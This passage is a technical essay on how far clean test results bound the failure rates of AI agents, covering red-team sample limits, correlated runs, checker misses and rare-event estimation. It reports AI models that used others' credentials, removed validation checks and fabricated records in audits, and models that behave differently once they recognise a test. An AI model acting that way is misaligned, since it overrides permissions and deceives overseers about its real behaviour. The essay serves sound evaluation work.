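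The confidence level is a separate choice from the tolerable failure rate. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for companies that buy AI controllers as sealed programs. In that test, the confidence level deals with the uncertainty from a limited sample, while the tolerable rate is how much risk the buyer accepts. Going from 95% to 99% confidence replaces the 3 in the formula with 4.6, so it takes about 50% more examples. A tolerable rate ten times lower takes ten times as many examples at the same confidence level. "99.9% confidence" therefore sounds more impressive than it is, because about 690 examples without a failure are enough for 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

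Often the easiest way to reduce the number of examples is to make violations less harmful. The reactor software that Littlewood and Wright describe only had to meet a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which is modest for a nuclear plant, because the plant had several other defences against an accident, including a simple backup system that used no software. The owner of a tidying agent can do something similar by keeping a daily backup. A stray deletion then takes the user an annoying half hour to fix, so the owner can tolerate many more of them.

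### When no affordable test is large enough

For some requirements, the formula gives more examples than anyone could run. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA worked this out for software that flies aircraft. The requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. With 10,000 copies running day and night, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

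They allow one exception, for a system that rarely receives input in real use but can be tested quickly. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 114 years shrink to 16 days, even with a single copy. An agent with one user benefits in the same way. Someone who has it tidy a folder once a day needs 27 years to reach 10,000 sessions, which a tester can run in a few hours. An agent with a million users doesn't benefit, because they run far more sessions than any tester can.

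Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns the same difficulty into a theorem about red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful outputs from an AI model. A harmful output there corresponds to a failing case here. According to the theorem, there is a failure rate below which no test within a given budget can produce an informative clean result. It rests on five premises:

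1. The tester compares two fixed possibilities, a failure rate $p$ that is too high and an acceptable rate $rp$. Kaur mostly uses $r = 0.5$, so the acceptable rate is half the other one.
2. A clean result counts as informative only if it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by some chosen factor $\tau$ or less. With $\tau = 0.5$, it has to at least halve those odds.
3. The tester can afford at most $N_{\max}$ examples.
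4. The rule for scoring an output as harmful stays the same throughout, and $p$ is the failure rate under that rule.
5. The examples are approximately independent, and each has the same chance of failure.

A test of $n$ examples produces no failures with probability $(1-p)^n$ if the failure rate is $p$, and $(1-rp)^n$ if it is the lower rate $rp$. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by the first probability divided by the second. Kaur's example uses 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. A model passes all 520 prompts 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower one. The ratio is 0.77, so someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance.

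More examples make the ratio smaller, but the budget limits how small it can get. With $N_{\max}$ examples, the ratio only reaches $\tau$ if the failure rate is at least about

$$p_{\min} = \frac{-\ln\tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}.$$

For a budget of 100,000 examples and $r = \tau = 0.5$, this is 1.4 in 100,000. If the rate in question is lower, 100,000 examples without a failure will not halve the odds.

The argument depends mostly on the budget and on the independence of the examples. Given those, the rest is arithmetic, which Kaur acknowledges is elementary and goes back to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Setting $r = 0$ and $\tau = 0.05$ turns the formula into $3/N_{\max}$, which is the rule of three again. The first two premises determine where the boundary lies. Comparing $p$ with zero instead of half of $p$ halves the boundary, and comparing it with 90% of $p$ raises the boundary fivefold.

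Kaur suggests choosing $\tau$ according to the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the tester starts undecided, $\tau$ should be 0.01. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a $\tau$ of 0.01 requires about 92,000 clean examples, compared with about 14,000 for halving the odds.

"Informative" has a narrow meaning here. A clean result on 100,000 examples still gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, whatever the true rate is, and Kaur's table of permissible claims allows such a bound for a test of any size. An owner who can accept 3 in 100,000 needs nothing more. The theorem is a problem for an owner who has to tell a rate of 1 in 100,000 from half that rate. Kaur puts equal stress on the theorem's more encouraging results for higher failure rates. For a rate of 1 in 100, 138 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds that the rate is 1 in 100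 rather than 1 in 200, and 458 cut them to a tenth, so AdvBench is large enough for both.

The obvious way around the theorem's limit is to run more examples, which may be realistic for the harness. At the speed in the Hypothesis report quoted earlier, ordinary code runs 100,000 examples in 90 seconds and a billion in ten days. The limit mainly affects tests with a live model.

A stricter scoring rule can also help, because it counts more events as failures and so raises $p$. The tester of the tidying agent could count every *attempt* to delete a file outside the folder, including those that the permission filter blocked. Attempts may be common enough to measure even if actual deletions are not. To estimate the deletion rate precisely from the attempt rate, the tester then has to find out how often an attempt gets past the filter.

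Kaur's most promising suggestion is to search for failures instead of waiting for them to occur at random. Suppose a skilled red team finds a violation in 90% of unsafe models and in 10% of acceptable ones. If it then finds nothing in a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A random test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to achieve this at a rate of 1 in 1,000. But these percentages are invented, and a real red team would have to measure its own on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. If it found violations in 90% of both kinds, finding nothing in a new model would be no evidence either way. A search also counts as only one example, even if it involves hundreds of prompts, because each prompt depends on earlier answers. Kaur considers it an open question how well such searches work for very rare failures.

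For failure rates below the boundary, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for bigger tests and rely on other kinds of evidence. For the tidying agent, that would mean showing that the operating system blocks it from writing outside the folder. I find this convincing for rules that code can enforce. It helps much less with a rule like "the agent never promises a discount that the company does not offer", where a violation depends on wording.

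### Tasks with many steps

So far an example has been a complete run of the agent, but a run may contain dozens of steps. If the tidying agent issues 50 commands per run, it issues 10,000 commands in 200 clean runs. Counting each command as an example would seem to give a bound of 0.03%.

If 200 runs of 50 commands each produce no violations, the rule of three puts the chance of a violation on a single command at no more than 3/10,000, or 0.03%. A whole run has up to 50 times that chance, or 1.5%. Applying the rule to the 200 runs gives the same answer, since 3/200 is also 1.5%. Counting commands instead of runs makes the sample look larger without adding any evidence about whole tasks.

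By the same multiplication, if the failure rate per task is at most $3/n$, the chance of at least one failure in $B$ tasks is at most about $3B/n$. After 10,000 runs without a failure, that bound stays below 1% for at most 33 tasks.

Multiplication can also help the tester when a violation requires several steps to go wrong in sequence. To leak a password, for example, an agent might have to find it, get past a network filter and then send it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of such sequences. The tester divides the task into $k$ milestones, starts the agent at the beginning of each one and checks whether it ever passes. The result is clean if the agent never passes any milestone.

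What a result without failures shows about a long series of attempts depends on how much progress each failed attempt erases. Let $k$ be the number of milestones, $p$ the chance of passing a milestone in one try, and $B$ the total number of tries at individual milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it has to pass all $k$ milestones in a row, and its chance of finishing is roughly $Bp^k$. If it keeps the milestones it has already passed, the chance is roughly $(Bp)^k/k!$, which grows much faster with $B$. Both formulas are for small $p$ and large $B$.

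Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their analysis to a published test by Phuong and colleagues, in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models attempted a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Each model failed all ten of its unguided runs at every milestone, which makes forty failures per model. With 97.5% confidence, forty failures are compatible with a chance of success of up to 8.8% at each milestone, if the chance is the same at all four. At 8.8%, the chance of passing four in a row would be about 6 in 100,000. Such a streak could begin at 166 points in a series of 169 attempts, so the chance of finishing the task stays just under 1%.

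That calculation assumes that a failure wipes out all progress. If the agent keeps its progress, the same forty runs can support a claim about only 10 attempts. An agent that saves its work to disk between attempts is probably closer to the second case, so testers should check what progress remains after a failure before they quote the larger number.

Both figures depend on the assumption that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. The test can't check this. Real use can differ from the test because the agent reaches a milestone in a state the tester didn't prepare, or because it learns from earlier attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a finding by Højmark and colleagues that estimates based on milestones can be too low.

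The assumption also fails if several steps go wrong for the same reason. For example, suppose the software drops the user's instruction from the model's context in 1% of sessions, and in those sessions the agent both finds the password and sends it. A tester who checks the two steps separately, in fresh sessions, will measure a rate of 1% for each and may multiply them to get 1 in 10,000. The real rate is 1 in 100, because both steps happen in the same sessions. A test of complete runs would measure the right rate, and about 300 runs would have a 95% chance of catching the leak.

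## When 10,000 examples are worth fewer

The upper bound of $3/n$ holds only if the examples are independent, the generator produces situations in the same proportions as real use, and the checker catches every violation. Tests of agents often meet none of these conditions. A clean result on 10,000 examples may then be no stronger evidence than a clean result on a few hundred good ones, and it may provide no evidence about some users.

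### Running the same situation many times

Realistic situations take work to build, so a tester may build only 100 and run the agent 100 times in each, for a total of 10,000 runs. But if the agent tends to do the same thing every time in a given situation, most of the runs in that situation repeat what the first few showed.

The correlation $r$ between two runs of the same situation measures this repetition. It is 0 if the outcome of one run doesn't help to predict the other, and 1 if all runs of a situation end the same way. Score each run 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and call the variance of one score $\sigma^2$. The total score of $m$ runs of one situation then has variance

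$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2[1+(m-1)r],$$

where the second term comes from the pairs of correlated runs. Different situations are independent, so their variances add up. Over $n$ runs in total, the average score, which is the tester's estimate of the failure rate, has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}[1+(m-1)r].$$

An average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent runs would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*:

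$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

With 100 runs per situation and $r = 0.5$, 10,000 runs are worth 10,000 / 50.5, or about 200.

| 10,000 runs as | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 situations, 1 run each | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 situations, 10 runs each | 5,263 | 1,818 | 1,099 |
| 100 situations, 100 runs each | 917 | 198 | 111 |
| 10 situations, 1,000 runs each | 99 | 20 | 11 |

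Most of the runs in the third row add little information. At $r = 0.5$, running each of the 100 situations ten times is worth 182 independent runs, and the other 9,000 runs add only 16.

Survey statisticians have used this correction for decades. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's work in 1965. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a related adjustment for language model tests that ask several questions about the same passage.

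The correlation varies a lot between tests of language models:

- In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied whom models mention in their answers, each of 120 prompts got 20 answers. The correlation was 0.258, so 2,400 answers were worth 407.
- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests advice on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions per rule. The correlation was about 0.9, which cut the effective sample size 40-fold, to about 130.
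- *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, has 225 scenarios and 6,750 runs. The repeats were so alike that counting them as independent would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small.

A tester can't just reuse one of these figures, because the correlation depends on the event. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example in which the same 1,000 rows of data were worth about 217 independent ones for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. The tester also can't estimate $r$ from a test with no violations, because there is nothing to correlate. They could estimate it from an earlier version of the agent that did fail, or from a more common event, such as blocked attempts to delete a file.

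The safe choice is to assume $r = 1$ and count situations instead of runs. If the agent passes every run in 100 situations, its failure rate is at most about 3%, whatever the correlation. Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in the formula for the bound is only a rough method, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which describes how the chance of failure varies between situations. For 100 situations with 100 runs each and $r = 0.5$, the rough method gives a bound of 1.5% and the beta-binomial model gives 0.58%. Both are far above the 0.03% bound that 10,000 independent examples would give.

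Situations can also be near-copies of one another. If a generator fills in 400 templates with 25 variations each, even a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template makes the 10,000 examples worth about 2,900 independent ones.

Repeated runs are still the right choice for measuring how the agent handles one situation, as AgentAssay does. Someone comparing two versions of an agent should run both on the same situations, because differences between the situations then largely cancel out. If the agent will only do twelve fixed monthly jobs, those twelve are all the situations that matter, and a tester who runs them equally often can count every run as a separate example.

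Repeats carry some information even when the tester turns off the model's random sampling. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reran questions under identical conditions on shared servers. Whether the answer was right stayed the same across runs on 99.0% of questions for one model and 92.1% for another.

### Situations the generator never produces

The tidying agent's generator might build its folders on a fresh virtual machine with no cloud-storage program. On many Windows computers, however, OneDrive has moved the Desktop folder into the OneDrive folder. An older Desktop folder may remain in the original place, so a user who asks the agent to tidy the Desktop may have two folders with that name.

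Suppose one user in five has this layout, and the agent cleans out the wrong folder in one of every 50 runs for those users. The failure rate in use is 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4%. Among 1,000 people who run the agent daily, four a day would lose files. The test would still pass after 10,000 examples, or 10 million, because the generator never makes two Desktop folders.

A clean result therefore bounds the failure rate only for the generator's own mix of situations. To extend the bound to real use, the tester needs to know how much the generator could under-represent any situation. If every situation turns up in the test at least $1/c$ times as often as in use, the failure rate in use is at most $c$ times the rate in the test, and the bound becomes $3c/n$. For example, if 20% of users have two Desktop folders but only 1% of the generated examples do, and no other situation is under-represented by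 more, then $c = 20$ and the bound after 10,000 examples is 0.6%. If the generator never produces that layout, no value of $c$ is large enough.

Kaur compared the prompts in two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The benchmarks imitate attackers, while the queries came mostly from ordinary users, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But a low failure rate on those benchmarks is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

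### Coverage checks and oversampling

A *coverage check* makes a test fail if too few of its examples are of a given kind. QuickCheck and Hedgehog, another property-testing tool for Haskell, both offer one. The tidying agent's tester could write

```haskell
cover 15 "two Desktop folders" (desktopCount tree >= 2)
```

to require two Desktop folders in at least 15% of the examples. A check like this would have exposed the problem with Claessen and Hughes's sorted lists, most of which had at most one element.

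A generator that aims for exactly 15% will, by chance, fall short of 15 in 100 examples nearly half the time, so Hedgehog lets the tester set a confidence level. Sample code on Hackage, the library of Haskell packages, requires at least 20% of the generated numbers to be 1 and sets the confidence to one billion. That means accepting a wrong verdict about once in a billion tests. Another test there also sets a minimum of 1,000 examples.

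The required share should come from data about users, such as a survey or usage records they have agreed to share. It also helps to count the runs in which the agent encountered the special feature, because a "~" file in a subfolder that the agent never opens doesn't test how the agent handles it. A coverage check can't reveal a layout that nobody thought to list.

Testers may also want a dangerous situation to occur far more often in their tests than it does for users. If 2% of the test folders contain a "~" file, the tidying agent fails in one example out of 500, so the tester needs about 1,500 examples for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If half of the folders contain such a file, about 60 examples are enough.

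This *oversampling* raises the failure rate in the test from 0.2% to 5%. Converting the 5% back into a rate for users requires knowing how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Importance sampling is a systematic way to do this conversion.

OpenAI's adversarial audits take oversampling further by having AI agents with a large computing budget search for situations in which a model misbehaves. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked them, and fabricating records. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how often the problems occur in real use.

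### Agents that recognise a test

Even a perfect mix of situations doesn't help if the agent behaves differently because it has recognised a test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. An agent that is careful only when it suspects a test could pass any number of examples and then delete a user's photos in real use.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 means that readings from inside the model connect its awareness to a concrete choice it made. cheema objects that the card contains little information on whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe than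 it is.

If the tidying agent recognised 43% of its tests and behaved perfectly in those, the other 5,700 examples would still give an upper bound of about 0.05% on its failure rate. But this assumes that the agent is as likely to recognise a test when the situation is dangerous as when it is harmless. If it recognises every folder with a planted trap as a test, passing all 10,000 examples doesn't show how it would handle a real trap.

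The evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick experiment and calls it very tentative. One added line told the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Anthropic found only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8. When its researchers suppressed the internal signals of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, they saw modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

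Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae describes a study in which OpenAI's researchers tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar cases from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, and in 5% to 24% of real ones. They often guessed wrongly what the test was about. Models succeeded in 61% of the runs in which they realised that they should respect warnings, but in only 23% of those in which they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

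Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

One remedy is to make the test more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) imitated the tools and message format of Claude Code, a widely used coding agent. When the tasks were ordinary coding work, even the best model could tell the test from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tasks that offered a chance to sabotage safety research were still easy to recognise as tests. Two Claude models mentioned that they might be in a test in 13% to 36% of those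 cases.

Tidying a folder is an ordinary task, so a test of it is easier to disguise as real use. The tester can copy the structure of real folders, use a real file system to produce the tool outputs, and avoid giveaways such as 500 files with the same creation time.

Testers can also check whether the model suspects it is being tested more often during tests than in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates, except in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. If the rates differ greatly, the tester may have to withhold a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

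### Violations the checker misses

Suppose the checker catches a share $s$ of violations. A random example then counts as a failing case with probability $ps$ instead of $p$. The usual calculation bounds $ps$ at $3/n$, so the bound on the failure rate itself is

$$p \le \frac{3}{ns}.$$

If the checker catches 60% of violations, 10,000 examples are worth 6,000, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.05%. If it catches only 10%, they are worth 1,000.

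This works if the checker misses violations at random, but usually it misses particular kinds. A checker that lists the files on the virtual machine's own disk will never detect a deletion on a network drive, so a clean result is no evidence about deletions there, even if $s$ is 99% overall.

A tester can estimate $s$ by planting violations. For instance, they could copy 300 finished runs, delete a file outside the named folder in each copy, and count how many of the deletions the checker reports. Some deletions should be hard to detect, such as those in hidden folders, or the estimate will be too high.

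Crashes are a less obvious source of missed violations. *Rollout Cards* (2026) examined 50 public repositories of agent research code for ways the code loses results. Some programs record a score of zero when the scoring function crashes, assign a fixed score when they can't read a model judge's verdict, or drop an interrupted run from the count.

In a property test where zero means "no violation", scoring a crashed run as zero turns the crash into a pass. Dropping crashed runs can also hide violations, because an agent that deletes system files may crash the machine, and the worst run would then be missing from the results. If 50 runs out of 10,000 have no verdict, the tester can't rule out 50 violations, which would be a rate of 0.5%. An improved checker can often settle these runs from their recordings. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, a revised detector reduced the undecided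 events for one model from 56 out of 155 to 6 without any new runs.

When the checker is a language model, asking it the same question ten times adds little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates that ten ratings of the same item by one model are worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. If the model misses a violation once, it will probably miss it again. A second checker that works differently, such as a file comparison or a person, is more likely to catch it.

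### How developers report zeros

Readers can make these corrections only if a report includes the numbers they need. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) looked for a reassuring safety result, preferably a zero, from each of eight AI developers. The search covered January 2025 to August 2026, and Singh found nothing suitable from Mistral AI. The first three results below count successes at potentially dangerous tasks, so a zero is reassuring.

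| Developer and model | Reported result | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 | Runs of a single task |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | Tasks solved in any of 30 attempts |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | Challenges solved in any of 5 to 30 attempts |
| Microsoft, Phi-4-Mini | 0% | Not stated in the claim |
| Amazon, Nova Premier; xAI, Grok 4; Meta, Llama 4 | A statement without a count | Not stated in the claim |

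OpenAI's ten runs give an upper bound of 26% for that one task and no bound for any other. Anthropic's zero comes from 120 attempts, 30 on each of four tasks. The upper bound would be 2.5% if all 120 attempts were independent, but it is 53% if only the four tasks are counted. Even the 53% bound holds only if the tasks are a random sample, which they may not be, and Singh cautions against treating any of these counts as independent trials.

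Microsoft's 0% is even harder to interpret. It could mean no failures in 50 examples, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 6%, or four failures in 1,000, rounded down to 0%.

Singh's audit doesn't show how common such omissions are, because Singh picked one claim per developer, and that developer may give full counts elsewhere. But Kaur found a similar gap in nine public reports on frontier models, where only one result included both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact total.

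Exact counts can also mislead if they mix units. Kaur's example is the report on Anthropic's Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a harmful response. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses. In one of the four cases, about half of the responses were affected. A reader can estimate what share of prompts can cause harm, but not what share of the responses users receive are harmful.

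For the tidying agent, a few more numbers would be enough: "We found no violations in 10,000 runs, ten in each of 1,000 folders. Every run received a verdict. The checker caught 285 of 300 planted deletions. Of the test folders, 20% had two Desktop folders, the same share as among our users." A reader can then count folders instead of runs, allow for the 5% of deletions that the checker misses, and get a cautious upper bound of 0.32% on the violation rate, about ten times the bound from counting runs.

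## Estimating failures too rare to sample

Suppose the owner of the tidying agent can tolerate one wrong deletion in 100,000 runs. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is no higher than that takes 300,000 examples without a failure, and measuring the rate takes far more. At a failure rate of $p$, a test of $n$ examples produces $np$ failures on average, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{np}$, so the relative error of the measured rate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. Reducing that error to 10% takes 100 failures, or 10 million runs, which would cost $300,000 even at three cents each. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, call the number of model runs needed at this level prohibitive.

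Several recent methods estimate such rates from a few hundred or a few thousand outputs. They use extra information from inside the model or from the pattern of its near misses, and they require assumptions that plain sampling does not.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* weights each failing case by its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test, to correct for oversampling. The "~" files are in half of the test folders but only 2% of users' folders, so their weight is 0.02/0.5, or 0.04. Multiplying the test's 5% failure rate by this weight gives a rate of 0.2% for users.

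An agent can also fail rarely in a perfectly ordinary folder, because the model chooses its output at random. The tester can then sample from an altered model that fails more often. If the original model produces output $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ and the altered one with probability $\tilde\pi(y)$, the estimate from $n$ outputs of the altered model is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{failing } y}\frac{\pi(y)}{\tilde\pi(y)}.$$

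A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities. The estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every failure that the original can, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong.

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files in 1 run out of 100,000, half the time with a shell command and half the time through Python. An altered model deletes files with a shell command in 1 run out of 10, but through Python in only 1 run out of 10,000. In a test of 1,000 runs, about 100 shell deletions turn up, and after weighting they add about 1 in 200,000 to the estimate. Nine times out of ten, no Python deletion turns up, and the tester reports about half the true rate. When one does turn up, its weight is a thousand times that of a shell deletion, and the estimate jumps to more than five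 times the true rate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

Much of the research therefore concerns how to alter the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) steer the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They can also let the steered model write only the opening of an answer and have the original finish it, which keeps the samples' weights from varying too much. They estimated rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

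Yang and colleagues instead retrain a copy of the model to produce the event. During training, they monitor how evenly the weights are spread across outputs and hold the copy closer to the original when a few outputs start to dominate. For one family of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. But the estimates were rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model, the 95th-percentile error across repeated estimates averaged a factor of about 16 for events rarer than 1 in 10 million.

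### Forecasting from the riskiest situations

This kind of importance sampling estimates how often the model fails on a single prompt, which is $q(s)$ for one situation $s$ in the earlier notation. An agent's owner also needs to know about situations that are missing from the test because they are rare.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how dangerous the worst of these will be. They measure $q(s)$, which they call the elicitation probability, for each query in a test. A query can have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and still produce nothing but harmless answers when tried a few times, so these probabilities reveal differences that a count of failures would miss. The forecast has four steps:

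1. Draw $m$ queries at random from the mix expected in real use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each, either from the model's token probabilities or by running the query many times.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and fit a curve to how they grow with the number of queries.
4. Extend the curve to the $n$ queries expected in real use.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The curve is

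$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-b},$$

where the fit determines $C$ and $b$. Taking logarithms again turns it into a straight line, which is how Jones and colleagues fit it. For instance, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,000. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a drop of a quarter. If it drops by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will fail about once in 178 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 49.

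The shape of the curve comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. In this theory, the largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. They also assume that the test queries come from the same mix as the real ones, and that ten queries are enough to show how the tail behaves.

Their main tests concerned misuse, with 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude (a factor of ten either way). Forecasts for the single worst query, made over a range of test sizes, were that close 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude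 on average. Misses this large can occur when the probabilities are tiny. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a follow-up, explains why forecasts tend to be too high, which is the safer direction. It also explains that a forecast can be too low when the test happens to miss a rare type of query with a high failure rate. If one folder in 10,000 has a layout that the tidying agent always mishandles, a sample of 900 folders will contain none 91% of the time, and a curve fitted to the other folders carries no information about that layout. Among 90,000 real folders, about nine would have it.

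Estimating each elicitation probability takes little compute when the failure is a specific sentence, because one pass through the model gives that sentence's probability. It takes much more when many different outputs count as failures. Jones and colleagues tested this harder case on Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling at least 100 answers to each query, and the forecasts remained accurate. For the tidying agent, 100 runs in each of 900 folders would be 90,000 runs, nine times the 10,000 in a plain test. Most folders with a failure probability below 1 in 100 would still show no failures.

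### Moving effort to risky partial outputs

Continuing a run that has already gone partly wrong is more likely to produce a failure than starting a new one. *Weighted ensemble sampling*, which physicists developed to simulate molecules, uses this fact. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to text.

The tester starts a fixed number of outputs with equal weights that add up to 1, and pauses them at set checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the tester groups the partial outputs by how likely they seem to lead to failure, then copies outputs in small groups and drops some from large ones so that all the groups are about the same size. Each group keeps its total weight, divided equally among its members, so it still represents the same probability. The original model then continues every partial output. The estimated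 probability of failure is the total weight of the outputs that end in failure.

For example, of 1,000 runs of the tidying agent, 990 might still be working inside Downloads at the checkpoint, while ten have begun listing files elsewhere.

| Group | Runs before | Total weight | Runs after | Weight of each run after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside Downloads | 990 | 0.99 | 500 | 0.00198 |
| Listing files elsewhere | 10 | 0.01 | 500 | 0.00002 |

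If five of the 500 risky runs end in a wrong deletion and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a plain test of 1,000 runs would have only about a 10% chance of producing any failure.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the tester forms the groups. But poor groups make it vary widely. If one run in the large group had ended in a deletion, it would have added 0.00198, about 20 times the rest of the estimate. The 500 risky runs also share only ten beginnings, so they are far from independent.

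In their main example, a small model wrote children's stories, and the rare event was a toxic story. Plain sampling gave an estimated rate of about 1 in 81,000. Sorting partial stories at random was much less efficient than plain sampling, equivalent to using 0.18 times as many samples. Sorting them by a toxicity score throughout was also less efficient, equivalent to 0.38 times as many, because the first words of a story give little indication of how it will end. The best version sorted by the model's internal activity at first and by toxicity later, which was equivalent to using 2.16 times as many plain samples.

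That is a modest gain. With 14,336 samples, estimates from the best version still had a standard deviation of 2 in 100,000, larger than the rate they were estimating. The method also had smaller errors than two forms of importance sampling on a test of harmful requests, but the failure rates there were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough for 10,000 plain samples to measure well.

A more practical advantage of weighted-ensemble sampling is that its samples can be reused when the tester changes the definition of a failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, so that more stories counted. Estimates from the old weighted-ensemble samples stayed within about 14% of the reference rate, while the importance-sampling estimates were about 60% too low at the lowest threshold. The models altered for importance sampling mostly produced stories that met the original threshold,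 so the newly included stories were rare in their samples. A tester who broadens "no deleted files" to "no changed files" would face the same problem.

### Amplifying a failure and extrapolating back

Developers often make a failure rare by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on good examples. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) reverse this change to the model until the failure is common, measure its rate, and use that to estimate the rate in the fine-tuned model.

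To *amplify* the failure, ALE compares the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next token before and after fine-tuning, $p_M(u)$ and $p_N(u)$. It then samples from

$$p_\alpha(u) \propto p_M(u)\left(\frac{p_M(u)}{p_N(u)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

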